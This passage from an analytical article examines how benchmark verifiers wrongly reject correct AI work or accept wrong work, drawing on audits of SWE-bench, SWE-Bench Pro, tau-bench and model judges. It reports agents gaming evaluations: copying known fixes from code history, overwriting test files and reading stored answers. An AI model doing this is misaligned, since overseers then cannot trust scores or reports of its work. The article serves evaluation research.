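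The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were chosen because o3 often failed them. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a problem look hard, so this selection concentrated bad tests in the sample. The 16% figure for all 500 problems is a minimum, because the audit did not re-examine the other 362. For tests that reject nearly everything, the true share is probably not much higher, because o3 regularly passed those 362. The sample contains almost no information about lenient tests, because o3 would have passed problems whose tests accept incomplete fixes, and those problems would have been left out of the audit. Epoch AI describes the error rate of SWE-bench Verified as relatively low, and OpenAI's result doesn't contradict that because it comes from a selected sample.

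The share of faulty problems, 16%, also can't be converted directly into a share of runs. A narrow test might reject nine in ten correct solutions or only one in ten, depending on how many use the required name. To estimate *r*, an auditor would have to judge individual solutions.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, published in July 2026, started with all 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews of these 286 followed. In one, AI agents that could run the tests and read the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed a view before consulting the filter's analysis. They labelled 249 tasks broken (34.1%).

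The table shows which error each of OpenAI's four kinds of fault is likely to cause:

| Fault | What happens | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Tests enforce details that the prompt doesn't specify | False rejection |
| Underspecified prompt | Tests enforce requirements that the agent could not reasonably infer | False rejection |
| Low-coverage tests | Tests barely check the requested feature | False acceptance |
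| Misleading prompt | The prompt points towards behaviour that the tests don't accept | False rejection of agents that follow it |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt from the OpenLibrary project. The description called for a single space, but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

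The reviewers agreed more about whether there was a fault than about what kind it was. The engineers' labels overlapped with the agent review's in 74% of cases. The largest gap was for low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

Lenient tests are more prominent in the LessWrong audit, which relied on Claude's analysis of the tests. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let people register with an invitation and no email address. Both of the task's tests supply an email address, so neither checks the new feature. The post's author suspects that the benchmark's designers collected any code change that touched a test, even if the developers had only updated an old test to match a new function signature.

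The difference from OpenAI's result is probably due largely to how each audit chose its tasks. OpenAI's filter drew partly on records of failed attempts, and an incomplete fix that passes leaves no such record. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so lenient tests could easily have remained among them. The LessWrong audit avoids this problem by sampling at random, but it depends heavily on one model's reading of the code.

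### Why broken tasks do not cap the score

OpenAI reports that the best models reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, those models must have passed some of the broken ones.

An agent with that score passes 587 of the 731 public tasks and fails 144. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agent review labelled broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers labelled broken.

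Lenient tests account for part of this, since they make a task easier to pass. But the engineers gave low coverage as the main fault on only about 69 tasks, which leaves 180 with other main faults. The agent must still have passed at least 36 of those. (This is a rough calculation, because the engineers often saw several faults in one task.)

An agent can also pass strict tests. The designers took these tests from the project's history, so they normally accept at least the original developers' solution. An agent passes if its solution matches that one in whatever details the tests check. Even in the flipt task, where the tests require an operator that works the wrong way round, an agent can pass by reproducing the developers' mistake.

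Some agents will guess the details that a task description leaves out. OpenAI concedes that a model might write a function called `get_annotation` without being told to, and names can often be inferred from the conventions of the surrounding code. Reviewers labelled a requirement as missing when they thought an agent couldn't reasonably infer it, but a model trained on a lot of similar code may infer more than they expected.

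Models can also remember the details. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. When OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for such knowledge, each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

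An agent can also look up the answer if the environment allows it. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from the coding-tool company Cursor, that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the known fix in 63% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. Its score dropped sharply once Cursor sealed the code history and restricted internet access. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the code history.

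The false rejection rate *r* of a strict test therefore falls as agents learn or find the original solution, and the score rises even if the agents are no better at programming. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 80% and the tests accept no wrong solutions. If *r* falls from 24% to 5%, the measured score rises from 60.8% to 76%. This effect may explain some of the rapid climb in SWE-Bench Pro scores. Similarly, OpenAI believes that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training.

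### Defects found while building a benchmark

Audits of public benchmarks start from finished verifiers. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, recorded the faults they found while building and auditing their own. In their benchmark, ReviveBench, agents restore old scientific software that no longer runs, or write a working engine, such as a circuit simulator, from a public specification. Hidden verifier programs check the results. Liu and colleagues logged 28 defects in these programs, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. They had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

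Some of the false rejections came from error tolerances that were too tight to meet with the method the specification prescribed. The usual check, running the reference solution through the verifier, may not expose this problem, because the reference and the grading formula may share the same assumptions. Liu and colleagues instead solved every case with the method the specification prescribed. They found four tolerances that the prescribed methods didn't meet, and removed one case.

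Other false rejections came from quantities that the specification never defined. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference because the reference included a scale factor missing from the instructions. In a simulated industrial controller, the reference program had a timing error that contradicted the specification's own worked example. Calibration missed the error because the verifier was comparing the reference program with itself. The error became apparent only when three models produced identical logs that ran one step ahead of the reference.

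When models agree on an answer that differs from the reference, that is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong, since models can share a mistake. In one case, four solutions agreed on an area that differed from the reference value, but the reference was correct. The values differed because two parts of the benchmark used different conventions for the area of a self-crossing polygon.

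The ratio of 24 to 2 doesn't mean that false rejections are twelve times as common as false acceptances, because a single defect can affect one case or hundreds. People also rarely check the verifier after a pass but are more likely to when a strong model fails unexpectedly, so a team that investigates surprises will tend to find the defects that reject good work. Still, people who knew their own benchmark well almost always suspected the model first, and a benchmark's users, who know its verifiers less well, seem likely to do the same.

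In Scale's study, Shi and colleagues used coding models to generate 603 scripted verifiers for office work such as spreadsheets and financial memos. Every verifier gave full marks to its reference answer, but a verifier can pass this check and still reject other correct answers. The verifiers also passed 99.5% of the individual items that Scale's model judge had passed, which suggests that they rarely rejected correct items, at least where the judge was right.

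The judge gave a score of 0.5 to a financial memo known to be perfect, because the software that prepared its input had extracted the memo's text and tables but dropped the charts. After Scale added a model that could read the charts, the same memo scored 0.98.

Shi and colleagues then tested the verifiers with bad work. They changed the most important number in the deliverable for each of 38 tasks, an error that would make the document useless in practice. None of the 38 verifiers failed the altered document. Twenty-five still gave it full marks, and the other 13 detected the error but lowered the total score by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

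## How many recorded successes are really failures?

To find false acceptances, an auditor rejudges runs that the benchmark recorded as passes. This gives *g*, the share of recorded passes that were really failures. Counting those runs as failures lowers the recorded score *m* by *gm*. Rejudging passes is harder than rejudging recorded failures, because a wrong patch that passes its tests looks correct until someone finds an input that breaks it.

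### Stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, all from the 30 highest-scoring agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. They then ran the patches against a stronger set of tests, which rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%) across 251 of the 500 tasks. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

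One rejected patch concerned the "Save as new" button in Django's admin pages. The button should appear for users who have permission to add records, but the agent's patch also required permission to change them. None of the original tests covered a user who could add records but not change them.

The new tests came from a two-stage process that used GPT-5. The first stage targets code that the existing tests never run. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference solution and the existing tests, and writes more tests. A program then finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed code or depend on it, and GPT-5 writes tests for any that are still uncovered.

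A test can run a line of code without detecting that the result is wrong, so in the second stage the model writes subtly broken versions of the reference solution that still pass the tests. In one astronomy task, a file reader had to recognise the marker "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. The broken version recognised only "NO" and "no", which were the only spellings in the original tests. For each broken version, the model adds a test that the reference solution passes and the broken version fails. Asking for more tests alone exposed bad patches on 190 tasks. Checking for uncovered lines raised that to 198, and using the broken versions raised it to 251.

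A model that sees the reference solution while writing tests may write tests that only that solution can pass. To prevent this, the first stage has the model find and loosen tests that depend on incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message. In the second stage, some of the rewritten solutions behave exactly like the reference, and the model loosens any test that rejects one of them. This second safeguard may be weak. In the paper's example, the equivalent solution differs from the reference only by a missing comment, and a solution that similar can't reveal an overly strict test.

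The researchers also inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 whose new tests were still too strict. In one pytest task, the issue was a crash when displaying binary data, but a new test also required the output to be no longer than 42 characters because the reference solution happened to use that limit. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests and kept the tasks in the results, where they still account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, more than a fifth. The safer figure excludes them, which leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15.2% of all the passing patches.

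The 53 tasks were 10.6% of the tasks before correction. Yu and colleagues call this a false-negative rate, but it doesn't measure how many correct patches the final tests reject. Two of the researchers examined 100 rejected patches and classified 47 as logic errors, 35 as incomplete fixes, and the rest into smaller categories. Because they were assigning error types to patches that had already failed, this is a weaker check than judging the patches blind.

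Whether a rejected patch is really a failure can also depend on what the task required. Another Django issue asked for a database password to be passed in a different way. The reference solution converts the password to text first, and 25 patches without this step passed the original tests. These patches fail if the password is stored as a number, but they are false acceptances only if the task required handling numeric passwords.

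The result depends heavily on which tool or model writes the tests. An earlier tool, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the open model GLM-4.7 on 50 tasks, both models' tests exposed bad patches on 31 of them, but the average score drop was 15.9 points with GLM-4.7 and 19.4 with GPT-5. The process also exposed bad patches on 97 of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and lowered scores there by 16.5 points. That sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the proportion for the whole benchmark would be lower.

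The false acceptance rate *a* is higher than *g* here. Thirty agents on 500 tasks make 15,000 runs, of which the original tests rejected 3,959. Adding the 2,184 wrong patches that those tests accepted gives 6,143 wrong runs, so the tests accepted 36% of wrong runs. The safer count of 1,683 wrongly accepted patches gives 30%. Both figures assume that the original tests rejected no correct patches. Because these agents succeed so often, even a high false acceptance rate makes only a fairly small share of their passes wrong.

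### What maintainers would merge

For a study published in March 2026, METR instead had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, review 296 patches from five AI models. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs on 95 tasks. By METR's counts, 265 had passed the tests, and the rest are probably failed patches included as a check. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. They decided whether to accept each patch as they would a real contribution, except that they didn't count missing tests against it.

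The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%. Test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests. On average, the merge rate was 34.9 points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. These gaps imply an average test score of about 58%, a raw merge rate of about 23% and an adjusted rate of about 33%.

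This adjustment uses the one-sided formula θ = *m*/(1 − *r*), with the maintainers as the verifier and *r* at 32%. It assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept bad patches. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between 15 and 29 points. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty, but the uncertainty is too small to explain the gap.

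Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only patches with one of the first two problems are false acceptances, since the agent's task on SWE-bench is to fix the issue without breaking anything else. The 24-point gap also includes the working patches that maintainers rejected, so it overstates the inflation caused by false acceptances.

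How much it overstates the inflation is hard to determine. METR repeated the analysis, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so nearly a third of it came from patches that were close to mergeable. METR also notes that the models had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise, and that better instructions might remove many of the style problems.

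The two studies agree only partly on which projects have the most problems. Yu and colleagues exposed bad patches on 28% of scikit-learn tasks, 47% of pytest tasks and 80% of Sphinx tasks. METR's adjusted gaps for the same projects were 18, 43 and 23 points. Scikit-learn has the lowest figure in both studies, but the highest is Sphinx in the first and pytest in the second. The order may differ because maintainers have different standards of style, or because some of the new Sphinx tests are too strict.

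METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which can only widen the gap. To check this assumption, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on one issue (3.7%). The sample was small, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 18%, and not random. Judging patches by whether maintainers would merge them also misses some false rejections, because a maintainer may turn down a correct but untidy patch. The result is therefore compatible with the higher rates of false rejection that other audits found.

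### Passing without doing the task

The simplest way to find false acceptances is to run an agent that can't succeed. Zhu and colleagues did this as part of their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers tasks, verifiers and reporting. They applied it to ten benchmarks and found flaws in the verifiers of seven.

On the airline tasks of τ-bench, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The do-nothing agent scored only 6% on the retail tasks. A second trivial agent replied with the entire contents of the database. It scored 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks because some verifiers only search the reply for a required phrase.

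However, τ-bench inflates an agent's airline score only when the agent leaves the records unchanged for the wrong reason, such as failing to understand the request. An agent that looks up the ticket, reads the policy and correctly refuses the request deserves to pass, so not every agent's score is inflated by 38 points.

The checklist turned up false acceptances elsewhere too:

| Benchmark | What the verifier accepted | Reported effect |
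|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Replies padded with irrelevant content, and empty replies to questions with no answer | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Code that fails on data shapes or memory layouts the tests never vary | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (programming jobs) | Any work at all, if the agent overwrites the test files | A score of 100% is possible |
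| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | Attack commands that appeared in a log, whether or not they ran | Scores 32.5 points too high |

WebArena's model judge also accepted a wrong answer to a task that asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes, but the agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53.

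The effects in the table aren't directly comparable. The KernelBench figure comes from retesting code that a model wrote. The SWE-Lancer figure is the score an agent could get by exploiting the flaw, and doesn't show that any model on the leaderboard did so.

Some of these faults have been repaired. Zhu and colleagues fixed CVE-Bench's check on attack commands and closed a shortcut through its internal network that had raised success rates by another 10 points. *WebArena Verified* replaced the phrase matching in WebArena. The evidence on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, is limited but encouraging. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the verifiers of 32 τ²-bench tasks with deliberately wrong solutions and confirmed no faults. This doesn't settle whether an agent that does nothing still passes tasks where the records should stay unchanged.

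Yin and colleagues also found new problems in a set of 267 tasks from seven benchmarks, and discarded 45 of the tasks because of faults in the original materials. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench. They discarded 35 of those because the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In another Terminal-Bench task, the verifier opens a web page and checks that no alert appears, so a run passes if the browser fails to start. On three SWE-bench Verified tasks, faults in reading the test report allowed a solution that changed nothing to pass. The researchers found these faults with solutions they had constructed for the purpose, so it is unknown how many passes by real agents are affected.

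### Models that approve flawed runs

When a language model is the verifier, false acceptance is often a larger problem than false rejection. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave model judges about 1,300 runs from OSWorld and VisualWebArena, as sequences of screenshots and actions, and compared their verdicts with those of the benchmarks' scripts. Every judge accepted failed runs more often than it rejected successful ones. The weakest judge in the results detected only 34% of failures, although the paper's summary says detection was "as low as 50%".

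| Judge | Failed runs accepted (*a*) | Successful runs rejected (*r*) | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% | 4% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 6% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 10% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 14% | 61% |

Each of these judges would overstate the score of any agent whose true success rate is below the crossing point. On OSWorld, the scripts passed 22% of the agent's runs, while the baseline judge passed about 50%.

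In one kind of error, the agent is asked to buy the cheapest product of some type but buys the first search result without sorting by price, and the judge then produces reasoning that justifies the purchase. Taking a majority vote over several of the judge's answers barely helped, because a single answer about a failed run was wrong about as often as it was right. The bias was worse when the judge had to choose between success and failure than when it could also answer "partial success".

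The scripts are imperfect too. Andrade and colleagues corrected clear errors in VisualWebArena's scripts and released the new version, but Dong and colleagues had found that 14% of the OSWorld failures they audited were really successes. Suppose 14% of the recorded failures here were also successes, and the judge correctly accepted all of them. The judge accepted 37 of every 100 recorded failures, so 14 of those acceptances would be correct and 23 would be false. Even under these assumptions, which favor the judge, it would have accepted 23 of 86 true failures, or more than a quarter.

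The bias was stronger with weaker judges and with runs by stronger agents, and choosing a judge from a different model family didn't remove it. Asking the judge to describe a successful run before it saw the real one helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash then detected 76% of failures instead of 55%, though it also recognised fewer successes (88% instead of 94%). GPT-5's detection rate rose from 78% to 87%. Models newer than GPT-5 will probably do better, since detection generally improved with the strength of the judge.

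A verifier's overall accuracy doesn't show which way it errs. Dücker and colleagues compared two verifiers, Gandalf and Archipelago, on the same banking criteria and found similar error rates of 9.2% and 10.3%. Gandalf's errors were split almost evenly between false acceptances and false rejections. For Archipelago, the paper reports an error rate and an F1 score for identifying unmet criteria, which together imply roughly 100 false acceptances and 150 false rejections. Archipelago would therefore slightly understate the share of criteria met, while Gandalf would get it almost exactly right. Small changes in setup can also shift the balance. Giving Gandalf written guidance on banking conventions made it mark criteria unmet 2.2 percentage points more often, with no measurable change in F1.

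The contrast is larger in VerifierBench, where models write verifier programs that Yin and colleagues test on hidden solutions. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned nearly the same combined score, 53.4 and 52.9 on a scale where guessing gets 0 and a perfect verifier gets 100. But Kimi K3's verifiers accepted 17% of wrong solutions and failed to accept 30% of correct ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol's accepted 4% and failed to accept 43%. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would score about 44% with Kimi K3's verifiers and 30% with GPT-5.6 Sol's.

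### Why the false acceptance rate depends on the agent

The value of *a* depends on the agent as well as the verifier, although the formula for the measured score doesn't show this. It is an average over the wrong runs that a particular agent produces, and some wrong runs are much easier to catch than others. Yu and colleagues' results for models running in the same simple agent setup show how much *a* can vary. The last column below assumes that the strengthened tests are right and that the original tests rejected no correct patches.

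| Model | Original score | Score with stronger tests | Share of passes rejected (*g*) | Implied *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 44.6% | 25% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% | 2.5% |

A likely reason is that weak models' wrong patches tend to crash or not address the problem at all, and almost any test catches those. A strong model's wrong patch more often handles the main case and misses an unusual one. METR saw something similar when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test score rose a lot, but so did the number of passing patches that maintainers said didn't work.

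Overly strict new tests could produce the same pattern, because a strong model has more correct patches for them to reject. Llama 4 Scout passed only 8% of its runs, so the original tests can't have accepted much more than 8% of its wrong patches. If *a* were the same for Claude 4.5 Opus, false acceptances would have added only about 2 points to its score, but the new tests lowered it by 16. Either *a* is much higher for Claude 4.5 Opus, or the new tests were mistaken in rejecting most of the patches behind that drop.

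An agent that looks for ways to pass can push *a* higher still. On SWE-Lancer, an agent that programs badly will usually fail the tests, while one that replaces the tests always passes. The verifier is the same for both agents, but their wrong runs are different. KernelBench had a similar weakness, since the correct results could remain in memory where the agent's code could read them. Yu and colleagues suggest that training contributes to the problem, because rewarding models for passing tests encourages them to do only what the tests check.

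VerifierBench includes 798 attack cases, solutions built to pass without doing the task. Some exploit a missing check, some fake a sign of success and others interfere with the verifier. The model-written verifiers accepted between 0.8% and 13.6% of them, depending on the model. They didn't consistently accept attacks more often than other wrong solutions. Verifiers written by Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 13.5% of attacks and 13.7% of all wrong solutions, while those written by GPT-6 Astra accepted 7.4% and 5.4%. A verifier can also accept few attacks because it rejects nearly everything. On tasks that check the final state, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted no attacks but only 23% of the correct solutions.

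These rates are averages over attacks that the researchers fixed in advance. A real agent can choose its attack, and may get feedback on what works. If one attack in ten gets past a verifier, *a* is 10% for an agent that picks among them at random and 100% for an agent that has found the one that works.

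## What happens when a score combines many checks or many attempts?

The formulas so far assume one verdict per run. Many benchmarks combine several verdicts, either because a task has many requirements or because the agent gets several attempts. A small error rate per verdict can then become a large error rate in the combined result, and the scoring rule determines whether false rejections or false acceptances grow.

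### When every check must pass

Suppose a task has *n* checks and a run passes only if it passes them all. Each check wrongly rejects a share *r* of the work that satisfies it. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake on one check makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely, a fully correct run survives with probability

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If *r* is 2%, a correct run passes all of its checks 82% of the time when there are ten, but only 36% of the time when there are 50. For a correct run to pass all 50 checks 95% of the time, each check could wrongly reject only about one correct item in a thousand. Gandalf, the verifier for banking tasks, has a false rejection rate of 6.8%, and every task in its sample has at least 67 checks. At that rate, a perfect piece of work would pass all 67 checks less than 1% of the time.

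False acceptances become rarer under the same rule. A run that breaks one requirement passes only if the relevant check misses the fault and no other check fails by mistake. With ten checks, *r* at 2% and a 10% chance of missing each fault, such a run passes 8.3% of the time, and a run with two faults passes 0.9% of the time. But if no check covers the broken requirement, adding checks for other requirements won't catch the fault.

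Designers can keep false rejections from piling up by letting a run fail a few checks, but then some real failures pass too. In ReviveBench, Liu and colleagues originally gave full marks on three criteria to any run that passed at least 90% of the cases. With 13 circuit designs, passing 12 was enough, so a run passed even though one of its circuits was provably wrong.

Adding checks can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to the verifier. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) counts a web task as a success only if the agent completes it and obeys every policy attached to it. This score fell from 18.2% on tasks with one policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more. For false rejections alone to cause that drop, each extra check would have to reject about 21% of compliant runs if there were four extra checks, or about 10% if there were nine. It seems more likely that the agents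 broke more policies because there were more to break, though verifier errors could have added to the fall.

### One set of verdicts, several scores

In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) gathered results from 30 agent benchmarks. Three of these had several recorded checks per task, so the researchers could score the same runs under different rules.

| Benchmark | Every check must pass | Mean share of checks passed | Half the checks must pass | Near misses |
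|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 0.17% | 29.27% | 30.28% | 8.2% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% | 1.1% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% | 0% |

A near miss is a run that failed under the strict rule but passed at least 80% of its checks. On the legal benchmark, five agents attempted 1,000 tasks once each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged between 23 and 194 checks per task. Fewer than ten runs passed every check.

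The gap between the strict score of 0.17% and the mean of 29.27% could exist without any verifier error. An agent that meets 29% of the requirements on every task has a mean of 29% and a strict score of zero. But false rejections could explain part of the gap. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of satisfied checks, a perfect run on a task with 60 checks, the benchmark's average, would pass about 30% of the time. Ignoring false acceptances, the true strict score would then be around 0.6%.

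The number of near misses limits how much of the gap false rejections can explain. A perfect run falls outside that group only if the judge wrongly rejects more than a fifth of its checks. Unless the judge is that unreliable, at most about 8.4% of the runs were perfect, and most of the gap must come from something else, such as incomplete work.

The mean is also biased. If the judge made errors at Gandalf's rates, with a false rejection rate of 6.8% and a false acceptance rate of 13.8%, a recorded mean of 29.3% would be about 10 points above the true mean of 19.5%. With the same error rates, the strict rule would fail nearly every perfect run.

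Nobody can tell from these data how much of the gap is verifier error, because they include the judge's verdicts but no independent labels to compare them with. A legal memo that passed 57 of 60 checks might have three real omissions, or the judge might have misread a perfect memo three times. Krsteski and colleagues also did not revalidate the tasks they collected.

### When any attempt may pass

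Some benchmarks give an agent *k* attempts at each task and count the task as solved if at least one passes. This score is usually called pass@*k*. An agent that never succeeds still gets a pass whenever the verifier makes one false acceptance, so with independent errors it scores

1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ

If *a* is 8.5%, which is one reading of Datacurve's figure for SWE-Bench Pro, the useless agent scores 8.5% with one attempt and 59% with ten. False rejections have little effect on the ten-attempt score, because a perfect agent is almost certain to pass at least once when *r* is 24%.

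The inflation makes weak agents hard to tell apart. Suppose another agent has a 10% chance of solving any task in each attempt. It solves 65% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but its measured score is 81%. The true gap between the two agents is 65 points, while the measured gap is 22.

*SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 36.2% of its programming tasks within ten attempts (pass@10). A verifier that accepted 4.4% of wrong runs, independently across attempts, would give the same score to an agent that never succeeds. The verifier therefore needs a much lower false acceptance rate for pass@10 than for a single-attempt score, though this doesn't mean that Claude's score is false.

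### Why repeated sampling has a ceiling

Developers also use verifiers to choose what to submit. They can sample solutions from a model until one passes, then submit that one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptances limit how well this can work, however many attempts the developer makes.

More attempts make it likelier that some solution passes, but they don't make a passing solution any likelier to be correct. The share of passing solutions that are correct is θ(1 − *r*)/*m*. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of submitting a correct solution. For a single model and task it amounts to:

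[θ(1 − *r*)/*m*] × [1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ]

The second factor approaches 1 as *k* grows, so the share of tasks with a correct submission can't exceed the first factor. For the agent with a true success rate of 10%, that limit is about 50%. After ten attempts, some solution has passed on 81% of tasks, but the submitted solution is correct on only 40%. With a perfect verifier, it would be correct on 65%.

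A weak model therefore can't catch up with a strong one by resampling if the strong model's first attempt is correct more often than the weak model's passing solutions. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to judge whether solutions were correct. Weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often, and several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

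Tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes late passes less trustworthy than early ones. Stroebl and colleagues represent this with two types of task, using values based on Llama 3.1 8B. The model solves easy tasks (58% of the total) 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time, and the verifier accepts a quarter of wrong solutions. A solution that passes on the first attempt is then wrong 16% of the time. If the first pass comes on the second attempt, it is wrong 42% of the time, and if it comes on the third, 58%, because most tasks that haven't passed by then are hard.

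Whether to stop early therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong submission. If there is no penalty, extra attempts never hurt. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct submission, the best number of attempts on HumanEval was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the experiment.

Later work supports the argument. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked mathematical solutions that a verifier had passed and found that more were wrong on problems that needed more attempts. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that a verifier's trade-off between accepting correct answers and accepting wrong ones determines how accurate this kind of sampling can be.

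Iyengar finds that stronger models have higher false acceptance rates, meaning that a larger share of their wrong solutions pass. On HumanEval, the rate ranges from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Weaker models' passing solutions are still wrong more often, because a much larger share of their solutions are wrong to begin with.

The ceiling follows from the algebra, so it isn't specific to these old models, but its height depends on the model and the verifier. Iyengar notes that the public tests of CodeContests, a set of competition problems, rarely accept wrong programs, so false acceptances have little effect there.

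### When every attempt must pass

A company that wants a dependable agent may care more about whether it succeeds every time. Levy and colleagues define all-pass@*k* as the share of tasks on which all *k* attempts succeed. False acceptances seldom matter under this rule, but a perfect agent now needs *k* correct verdicts in a row. With independent errors it scores

(1 − *r*)ᵏ

If *r* is 24%, the perfect agent scores 76% with one attempt and 33% with four. All the variation comes from the verifier, but someone who took the scores at face value would conclude that the agent is unreliable.

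### Errors that repeat on every attempt

These calculations assume that verifier errors are independent across attempts, but the same error can recur on every attempt at a task. For example, a test that requires a function name the task never states will reject a correct solution without that name, however often the agent submits it. If 24% of tasks have tests that reject every solution a perfect agent writes, and the rest have sound tests, the agent scores 76% whether it gets one attempt or ten.

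| Agent and scoring rule | Errors | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never succeeds, any attempt may pass | Independent | 8.5% | 30% | 59% |
| Never succeeds, any attempt may pass | Fixed to tasks | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Always succeeds, every attempt must pass | Independent | 76% | 33% | 6% |
| Always succeeds, every attempt must pass | Fixed to tasks | 76% | 76% | 76% |

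Most real errors probably fall between the two cases in the table, since a narrow test may reject some correct solutions and accept others. If attempts at the same task are independent, those cases are the limits, and the perfect agent's score over four attempts lies between 33% and 76%, depending on how unevenly the errors are spread over tasks.

The do-nothing agent that scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks is an example of the fixed case. If each attempt at a task had an independent 38% chance of being accepted, the agent would pass about 99% of tasks within ten attempts. But doing nothing leaves the same records every time, so its score should stay at about 38%.

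False rejections on SWE-bench Verified also seem to cluster by task. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two model judges look for tests that enforce details missing from the task description, and both flagged 117 of the 500 tasks. The top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. After a model loosened the flagged tests, 61% of 2,186 previously failed patches passed, which amounts to more than 1,300 apparent false rejections on at most 117 tasks.

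Some of these patches may have passed because the loosened tests were too weak. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests then passed. The difference between 61% and 29% still suggests that many of the rejections came from the tests for particular tasks.

Stroebl and colleagues consider false rejections less serious than false acceptances because a developer can keep sampling until a correct solution passes. But this works only if the verifier accepts some correct solution that the model is likely to produce.

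Separate checks on one run can share a mistake too. In ReviveBench's fluid-dynamics task, a 134-line program that simulated no fluid passed every check and received full marks after Liu and colleagues renamed one output field. The program calculated its answers from formulas printed in the specification and reported its own error as zero. *Verification Trap* (2026) used model-written tests to choose among 64 candidate programs. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely reduced wrong choices when the tests rested on a false premise.

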